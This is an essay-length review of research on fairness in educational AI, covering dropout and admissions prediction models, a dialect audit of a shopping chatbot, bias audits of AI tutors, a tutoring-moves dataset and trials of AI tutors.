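Including the attributes did slightly change how the models ranked students by risk of dropping out. Among the 6,939 online students in the test, those with low financial need moved up the risk list by 105 places on average, and those with high need moved down by 60. Yu and colleagues regard this as a small gain in fairness, because students with high need drop out more often and the model now rates them as less risky.

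Moving down the list helps students with high need if a flag leads to probation or lower expectations from teachers. If advisers instead offer support in list order, the same change makes some of these students wait longer, even though 46% of students with high need dropped out, compared with 41% of those with low need. Kizilcec and Lee make the same distinction in their chapter, between academic probation and a personal tutor, but the 2021 study doesn't apply it to the rankings.

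Yu and colleagues conclude that it is better to include the attributes. They cite the small change in ranking and add that leaving the attributes out could be "construed as subscribing to a 'colorblind' ideology", which critics see as a way of preserving racial inequality.

### The objection to using demographic data

Ryan Baker, a co-author of the GPT values study, takes the opposite view. He, Esbenshade and colleagues argue in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* that universities and schools should use demographic data to check models for bias and only rarely to make predictions.

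One practical reason they give is that an adviser can do something about a student's absences but not about her race. If homelessness causes both absence and dropout, a model that includes homelessness may give less weight to absence and so draw less attention to the problem the school can act on. A fixed attribute also keeps a student's risk score high after the school has helped her.

They also worry about bias in the outcomes a model learns to predict. In a study presented at an early conference on learning analytics, adding students' race improved predictions of course grades. Among students with the same assignment marks and participation, those from a disadvantaged racial group got lower final grades. A model that includes race can predict these grades more accurately by reproducing the instructors' bias, and telling those instructors that the students are at risk may reinforce it.

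Broad demographic categories can also lead a model to misjudge individual students. Nearly 40% of Black students in Seattle speak a language other than English at home, so a model that treats them as one group may serve many of them badly. A model that uses these categories may also underestimate the risk for a failing student from a wealthy White family.

Baker and colleagues answer the charge of colour-blindness by arguing that staff who see race listed as a risk factor may blame a student's culture and overlook what the school is doing. This is plausible, but they do not test it. They call for studies of how staff interpret and act on predictions.

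The two sides agree on the main result, that the attributes made no significant difference to accuracy or group fairness at this university. They disagree about an earlier study led by Yu. Kizilcec and Lee write that demographic data made the study's predictions of course performance more accurate, while Baker and colleagues write that the data made them substantially worse.

They disagree about what to do mostly because their values differ. Yu and colleagues want to include the attributes to acknowledge that students face unequal conditions, even if this barely changes the predictions. Baker and colleagues care more about whether a prediction helps an adviser act, and want anyone who includes the attributes to justify doing so. The choice had little practical effect at this university. It matters more when the attributes strongly influence predictions, and Baker and colleagues report that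 a single demographic variable accounts for over a quarter of the predictive power of some models in use. In such cases, their concern about biased outcomes is a good reason to leave the attributes out until someone has checked why they predict so well.

Both approaches require universities to collect demographic data. Without it, Yu and colleagues could not have found the gaps in the on-campus model.

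### Other universities and later years

A university without enough data of its own may want to use another university's model. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which Kizilcec co-wrote, tested this at four US public universities. The share of first-year students who returned for a second year ranged from 57% to 98% across the four. Privacy rules made it hard to share student records, so the universities exchanged only the trained models.

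The researchers compared each university's own model with three alternatives: another university's model used unchanged, an average of the predictions from the other three universities' models, and a new local model that took the other models' predictions as extra inputs. They measured performance by AUC, here the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen returning student above one who doesn't return. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

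A single borrowed model gave mixed results. Averaging three borrowed models worked about as well as using the local model at all four universities, and the more complex combination did no better. Gardner and colleagues measured fairness as the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among four groups of students, defined by sex and minority status. Borrowed models were not significantly less fair than local ones, and more accurate models were not less fair than less accurate ones.

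Even so, the gap between the borrowed models' best- and worst-served groups was statistically significant in 20 of the 24 combinations of university and method. In 17 of the 24, the models had the lowest AUC for women who were not from underrepresented minorities. Checking sex and minority status separately would have hidden some of these gaps.

AUC also measures only how well a model ranks students. A model from the university where 43% of students leave might rank students well at the one where 2% leave, but still flag far too many of them unless staff reset the threshold. All four universities are also American. Gardner and colleagues cite an earlier study, also co-written by Kizilcec, in which models trained on US data were much worse at predicting achievement in less developed countries.

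The disadvantaged group can differ from one dataset to another. *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025) reports that prediction models wrongly predict failure more often for Black and Hispanic students who go on to graduate. According to AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, the research used national data on 15,244 students, and no single correction removed the disparities under every definition of fairness. Gándara and Anahideh measured different errors from Gardner and colleagues, so the results do not contradict each other, but a university cannot assume it knows which group its model will disadvantage.

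Results can also change over time. Yao, Tang and colleagues, including Kizilcec and Yu, distinguish two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the students change, for example because more older people enrol. In a concept shift, the link between a feature and the outcome changes. For example, if a university starts letting students retake failed courses, a poor first term may become a weaker sign that a student will leave. Training on more past years gives a model more examples, but some may reflect how the university used to work. Either kind of change could affect one group more than another, so a model that was fair when the university adopted it may not stay fair.

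The 2021 and 2023 studies tested their models on later students, which is a stricter test than setting aside some students from the same years. *Why Do Students Drop Out of University?*, a Prague University of Economics and Business analysis of bachelor's students in Prague from 2013 to 2018, also tested its models on later data. It found that academic performance predicted dropout better than entry characteristics such as age, gender and citizenship. This supports the finding that demographic data adds little once a model has students' results, but it does not show whether the models' errors stay evenly distributed between groups.

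### Ranking college applicants without race

In June 2023 the US Supreme Court effectively banned affirmative action in college admissions, the practice of giving special consideration to applicants from historically marginalised groups. Colleges that used race in their ranking models had to remove it. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey, Kizilcec and colleagues simulated how this change would affect which applications staff read first.

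The researchers used 59,833 applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused US university. They trained a model on three years of applications to predict admission, then used it to rank the 15,540 applicants of the 2022–23 cycle. They treated the top 20% as the pool that staff would read first. They then removed 12 features describing race and ethnicity and repeated the process. In separate comparisons, they removed only the applicant's intended major, or all 29 features that applicants cannot control, such as race, sex and family education.

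| Top 20% of applicants | All features | No race | No major | No uncontrollable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities | 53% | 20% | 52% | 15% |
| Low-income applicants | 31% | 26% | 32% | 16% |
| Actually admitted or waitlisted | 47% | 49% | 46% | 46% |

Removing race cut the minority share of the top pool by 62%. The average test score rose only from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, about the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT admissions test.

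Removing protected attributes had far more effect here than in the dropout study because the models predicted different things. The dropout model predicted whether students would return, and race barely improved that prediction. The admissions model was trained to reproduce past decisions by staff who had been allowed to consider race. Minorities made up 16% of all applicants but 51% of those the staff admitted. Much of the fall in diversity therefore comes from training a model to reproduce these decisions without information that the staff had used.

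The measures of merit have limits too. Test scores were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to rise, and about a third of applicants in the test-optional years did not submit any. The other measure, whether the university had admitted or waitlisted the applicant, reflects the old policy. The simulation gives good evidence that removing race did not produce a pool with much higher test scores, but it cannot show which applicants would have done best at college.

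Lee and colleagues also examined how much an applicant's place depended on chance. They trained the model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same data and counted how often each applicant reached the top 20%. If M₁ of the M models put an applicant in the top pool and M₀ do not, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about her is

self-consistency = 1 − 2M₀M₁ / (M(M − 1))

They called an outcome consistent if this measure was at least 0.95, which requires about 97.5% of the models to agree. Only 9% of applicants were consistently in the top pool, 60% were consistently outside it, and the other 31% depended on the resample. When the models did not use race, the share consistently in the top pool fell to 5% and the share that depended on the resample rose to 42%. Comparing group averages would not reveal this problem, because the make-up of the pool can stay almost the same while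 the people in it change.

The study's title covers more than its simulation, which ranked applications for review but did not select students for admission. Lee and colleagues assume that reading order affects admission because places may run out before staff reach the later applications, but they could not measure the size of this effect. The result also comes from one highly selective university. Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025) estimate in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* that the effects of such policies vary with a college's selectivity.

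Colleges may also respond to a ban by changing what they look for in applicants, which the simulation leaves out. The University of California, Los Angeles, was already under a state ban when it adopted a broader review in 2006, after protests over low minority enrolment. According to *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, the change raised the minority share of admitted students by about 3 percentage points, but mostly affected which applicants the university chose within each racial group. Lee and colleagues note that, in early reports after the 2023 ruling, minority enrolment fell at many selective colleges, sharply at some, but not at every one.

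## AI tutors, teachers and the study of human tutoring

AI tutors interact directly with students, often with no teacher watching, whereas dropout and admissions models give staff a prediction to act on. Kizilcec argued in a 2023 article that progress with AI in education depends on understanding educators. He and his Cornell colleagues Emma Harvey and Allison Koenecke also asked educators what they feared from tools built on LLMs, and compared their answers with those of the people who make the tools.

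### What providers and educators worry about

*Don't Forget the Teachers* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2025) reports on 29 interviews from November 2023 to February 2024. Six were with staff at different education technology providers, each with at least 10,000 active student users. The other 23 were with educators, mostly teachers and instructional support staff. Each interview began with an open question about concerns before moving to particular harms, such as biased content or privacy violations, so the researchers could tell which concerns people already had.

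The providers worked mainly on harms visible in a model's output: toxic or biased content, leaks of personal information and false statements. They used automatic filters and human moderators, but most acknowledged that they could not guarantee safe output. Some therefore used LLMs only to write material that staff checked before students saw it. Several disliked depending on OpenAI and a few other companies. One said it had to retest prompts and safeguards whenever the underlying model changed.

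Educators knew about these problems, but most felt able to handle them. One had seen an AI tool fail to produce content about non-white people and built a class discussion around it. Ten relied on intuition to recognise AI-written work, while three used detection software. The software can be badly wrong about students who write in a second language. One educator described a student whose essay a detector rated 98% AI-generated. The student said she had written it in Chinese, then used Google Translate, Grammarly and a friend's corrections. The school had considered removing her from the programme.

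Without prompting, 17 of the 23 educators mentioned the time they spent researching and vetting AI tools, and 15 feared that students would learn less or stop thinking critically. Others worried that students would become isolated, that teachers would lose control of their classrooms, or that only richer districts could pay for good tools. Nearly all the providers also wanted to know whether their tools helped students learn, though they did not agree on how to measure it. None of the providers raised the educators' other four concerns.

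Harvey and colleagues conclude that educators worry more about these broader effects than about faulty output. The interviews are weaker evidence for this than for the gap between the two groups. The researchers rated how concerned each educator was about faulty output, but for the broader effects they recorded only who brought them up. They rated 11 educators as highly concerned about false statements, so many did not regard that problem as solved. The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts, with 14 educators positive about LLMs and three negative. All but two of the 29 interviewees were in the United States.

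The researchers recommend that providers design tools so that teachers can supervise how students use them, and that regulators publish independent reviews. They also want schools to consult teachers before buying a tool and not penalise those who decline to use it, and they suggest helping teachers build their own tools. Independent reviews would save teachers time, but supervising students' chats would take up more of it. The teachers interviewed felt able to catch a model's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could.

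### A chatbot's answers in six kinds of English

A teacher who reads a student's chat can correct a wrong answer, but can't tell whether a student who writes differently would have got a better one. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) describe an audit that tests for this difference. The auditor collects realistic questions, rewrites them in several dialects without changing the meaning, and compares the quality of the replies. This applies similarity-based fairness to people who ask the same thing in different words.

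They tried the method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, using Amazon's published example questions. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules recorded by linguists, to turn the Standard American English questions into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then removed capital letters, removed punctuation and added typos, one step at a time. They entered all 720 versions by hand in Amazon's app and noted which replies were incorrect and which were unsure, for example because Rufus asked for more details.

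Rufus gave significantly more incorrect replies to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. Many of the errors arose because African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be". Rufus got 6 of 108 product questions wrong (6%) when they included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?". When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases (69%). A developer should be able to fix such a specific fault fairly easily.

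The audit found no significant difference for Chicano English, but this is weak evidence of equal service because Multi-VALUE has few rules for that dialect and left many of the questions unchanged. The audit also tested only text. Harvey and colleagues caution that it shows bias against text in African American English but does not by itself show bias against Black Americans, who may write to a chatbot quite differently.

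The study also does not test a tutor. The researchers use Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy, only as a hypothetical example of how an audit could work. An audit of a tutor would need a different measure of quality, because refusing to answer is a fault in a shopping assistant but may be good practice in a tutor.

### When a tutor adapts to the student

Kizilcec co-authored *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), an audit of LiveHint AI, a tutor that helps students with maths problems from the company Carnegie Learning. The audit compared how the tutor behaved when it ran on different foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models on which products such as tutors are built.

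Carnegie Learning's director of AI engineering described the audit in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025). The researchers wrote prompts for simulated students and varied them by adding "I am Spanish", changing American English to Indian English, or adding typos and slang. The foundation models responded differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely to switch to Spanish when a student mentioned being Spanish, and to add explanations in simpler language when a prompt contained typos or slang.

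Whether this counts as bias depends on the student. Simpler language may help someone who is struggling, but a strong student who types carelessly would get an easier lesson than she needs. The director suggests letting students or teachers choose the language. The post comes from the company that sells the tutor and gives no figures, so the size of the differences is unclear.

Education Week (2026) printed examples of AI writing feedback for students of different backgrounds. The feedback for a white student was to add more specific evidence from the article. A Latino student got less help with the argument. That feedback covered capital letters and standard spelling, and it relied on a stereotype in suggesting "family responsibilities" as a point to add.

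In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) tested five AI tutors on a larger scale, using questions in maths, physics and chemistry. The tutor's instructions described the student, for example as female or male, or as an immigrant or native-born. Another LLM played the student, and its instructions stayed the same however the tutor's instructions described the student. A third LLM scored the tutor's messages on five aspects of teaching, such as whether they identified the student's mistake and whether they gave away the answer. Four other measures, such as the length of the tutor's messages, came directly from the transcripts.

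For each question, the researchers took the difference in score between two descriptions of the student. They ranked these differences by size, added up the ranks of those favouring one group (W⁺) and of those favouring the other (W⁻), and calculated

r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

An r of 0 means the differences balance out, and 1 or −1 means they all favour the same group. Zhao and colleagues recorded a fairness violation whenever the 95% confidence interval for r excluded zero. With five tutors, three subjects and nine measures, there are 135 such tests for each pair of groups, and about seven would show a violation by chance even if the tutors treated everyone alike. The overall pattern is therefore more informative than any single violation.

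The smallest model was the most consistent tutor, while the four more capable ones all showed wide gaps. Extra training in teaching methods changed where the gaps appeared but did not remove them. Information about first language and immigration produced larger gaps than information about gender and family income. The dialect audit had also found that language matters, but it changed how the user wrote without stating who the user was. EduFair-Bench did the reverse, and an actual student may reveal her background in both ways. The tutors in the benchmark ran on small or mid-sized models, such as GPT-5-mini, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

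### From tutoring sessions to tutor moves

These audits also need a standard of good tutoring. EduFair-Bench gives tutors higher scores for withholding the answer and dividing a problem into steps. Many teachers would agree with this standard, but Kizilcec says researchers know remarkably little about which of a tutor's actions lead to learning. He leads the National Tutoring Observatory at Cornell, which collects records of human tutoring to find out. The observatory includes researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

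Kizilcec told Sarlin in *Teaching AI to Teach*, a 2025 podcast interview, that the Observatory was working with seven tutoring providers. It began with school mathematics because of its funders, the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. He wants the data to improve AI tutors as well as research, because he thinks the text used to train LLMs includes no large record of what good teachers do.

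Before the Observatory can share a session, it has to protect the privacy of the people in it. If a student types that she is Maya from Lincoln Middle School, two language models trained on transcripts with hand-labelled personal information mark the name and the school. A program then replaces them with another plausible name and school. This keeps the sentence readable and gives some protection when the models miss a real name, because readers cannot easily tell it from the invented ones.

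The next step is to label the tutor moves, which are single instructional actions such as giving a hint or asking for an explanation. *Tutor Move Taxonomy* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), which Kizilcec co-wrote, defines 28 moves. Most belong to a category called learning support, which ranges from moves that make students think to moves that leave them passive. Suppose Maya forgets to divide by 2 and answers x = 12. The table shows invented replies, with the most demanding first.

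| Tutor's reply | Tutor move |
|---|---|
| "How did you get 12?" | Prompting self-explanation |
| "Can you find the slip in your last step?" | Prompting self-correction |
| "Think about what the 2 in front of x means." | Giving a hint |
| "After subtracting 6, divide both sides by 2." | Explaining the procedure |
| "x is 6." | Giving the answer |

The question "Does that make sense?" falls outside this scale. Zhou and colleagues call it probing, because the student can simply say yes, and they count it as a way for the tutor to decide what to do next.

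Two experienced teachers labelled transcripts independently to test whether the definitions were clear. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa rose from 0.65 in the first round to 0.78 in the second. If chance agreement were 10%, a kappa of 0.78 would mean the teachers agreed on about 80% of labels. Both teachers were co-authors who had spent hours refining the definitions together, so people who only read the definitions would probably agree less often.

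### The first Million Tutoring Moves release

Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) describe the Observatory's first public dataset in *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)*. The dataset contains 4,654 maths sessions with 274,121 utterances, and they call it the largest public dataset of tutoring interactions so far. The name refers to a goal of one million moves in later releases.

In a test on 100 transcripts, the privacy system found 97.7% of the personal information. The test transcripts averaged about 5,100 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 389 for the released transcripts. They probably came from a different kind of session, so the share that the system misses in the released data could be higher or lower.

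All the sessions come from UPchieve, a non-profit that offers free online tutoring at any hour to low-income US middle and high school students. UPchieve is a useful place to start because Kizilcec wants to avoid a dataset that covers only "rich white neighborhoods". But its students request a session when they want help, often with a tutor they have never met. Digital Promise's *How Three Organizations Are Using GenAI to Advance Equity* (2024) describes these tutors as volunteers. What works in these sessions may not work in a timetabled class for pupils who don't want to be there, or with a paid tutor who sees the same child every week.

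The transcripts also leave out much of each session. The sessions total more than 4,000 hours and average over 50 minutes, but the average transcript has only 389 tokens, which takes a few minutes to read aloud. Students presumably spent much of the time working or using the shared whiteboard, which the release does not include. The paper mentions no data on students' race, gender or first language, so researchers cannot use the release alone to compare how tutors treat different groups.

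Tutors produced about 67% of the tokens. In the podcast, Kizilcec praised efforts to make teachers talk less and students more, so by his standard these tutors may talk too much. A model trained to imitate them would learn their good and bad habits. To tell these apart, developers would need to know which tutoring moves were followed by learning, but the paper describes only transcripts, not test scores or other outcomes.

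Kizilcec told Sarlin that the Observatory plans to connect sessions with test scores, whiteboard data and the short quizzes that some students take at the end. Even with these data, a simple comparison could make giving the answer look harmful when it helps, if tutors do it mostly with students who are already confused. Zhou and colleagues plan to use statistical methods that adjust for differences between students, but these methods can adjust only for recorded differences. Randomly assigning tutors to use different moves would be a stronger test.

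### Trials of AI tutors

Kizilcec thinks an AI tutor should ask students what they think before it explains anything. He has quoted his collaborator Justin Reich's line that a good tutor questions students' answers while LLMs answer their questions. He expects more from improving the chatbots that millions of students already use than from building a better tutor that few would adopt. He says the aim is not to replace teachers.

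A trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, described in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), tested a tutor close to this ideal. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial maths sessions for two years. The researchers had Khanmigo coach students without giving them answers. Assigned students gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in maths over a school year. This small gain is similar to what students get from Khan Academy's exercises without AI, so the tutor itself may have added little.

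Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The trial therefore does not refute Kizilcec's view that questions teach better than answers, because few students had the kind of conversation he has in mind. But it does show that good questions are not enough. Kizilcec told Sarlin that a tutor also has to keep students' attention and motivate them, but the first dataset is a poor guide to this because everyone in it had asked for a tutor.

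Tools that keep a person involved have had more encouraging results. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports that AI improved students' results in two randomised trials of live maths tutoring by chat. In one, with 165 students aged 13 to 15, Google's LearnLM drafted replies and a human tutor approved or edited each one before the student saw it. This supports using AI alongside tutors, but a trial of the combination does not show how much the human review contributed.

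*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reported on two studies led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. One followed 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona who had access to Goblins, an AI maths tutor that students can talk to aloud in several languages. Teachers chose the problems and decided who should use it. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who did less. Half the students reached that level, including some who are often hard to engage, such as English learners. Liu credits the spoken conversation, and Barshay suggests that teachers' control also helped, which would fit Harvey and colleagues' recommendations. But students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, and the keener ones might have done better anyway.

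The other study was a randomised trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Liu assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the university's own AI assistant to their courses, while the rest taught the same courses without it. The assistant reduced students' engagement and grades. This study had the stronger design of the two, but it randomised only 30 instructors, and a university assistant for many subjects is a different product from a maths tutor for children.

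Kizilcec told Sarlin that his office hours are emptier than ever, and he thinks this is because students go to ChatGPT for a quick answer. He wants instructors to set team assignments and find other ways to get students talking to one another. His early research on online courses found that people who enrolled with a friend were much more likely to finish.
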